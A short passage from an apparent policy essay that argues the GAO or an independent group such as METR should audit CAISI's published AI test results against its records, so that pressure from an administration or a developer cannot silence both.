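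The second body should depend on different people than the first, but it need not be more powerful or more virtuous. Congress already has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO could check CAISI's published results against CAISI's test records if Congress gave it access and enough technical staff. A private group such as METR, which UK AISI chose to review its July incident, knows more about testing models, but Hatheway notes that METR gets early access and computing credits from the developers. It would be harder for an administration that could pressure CAISI, or a developer that could pressure METR, to silence both.
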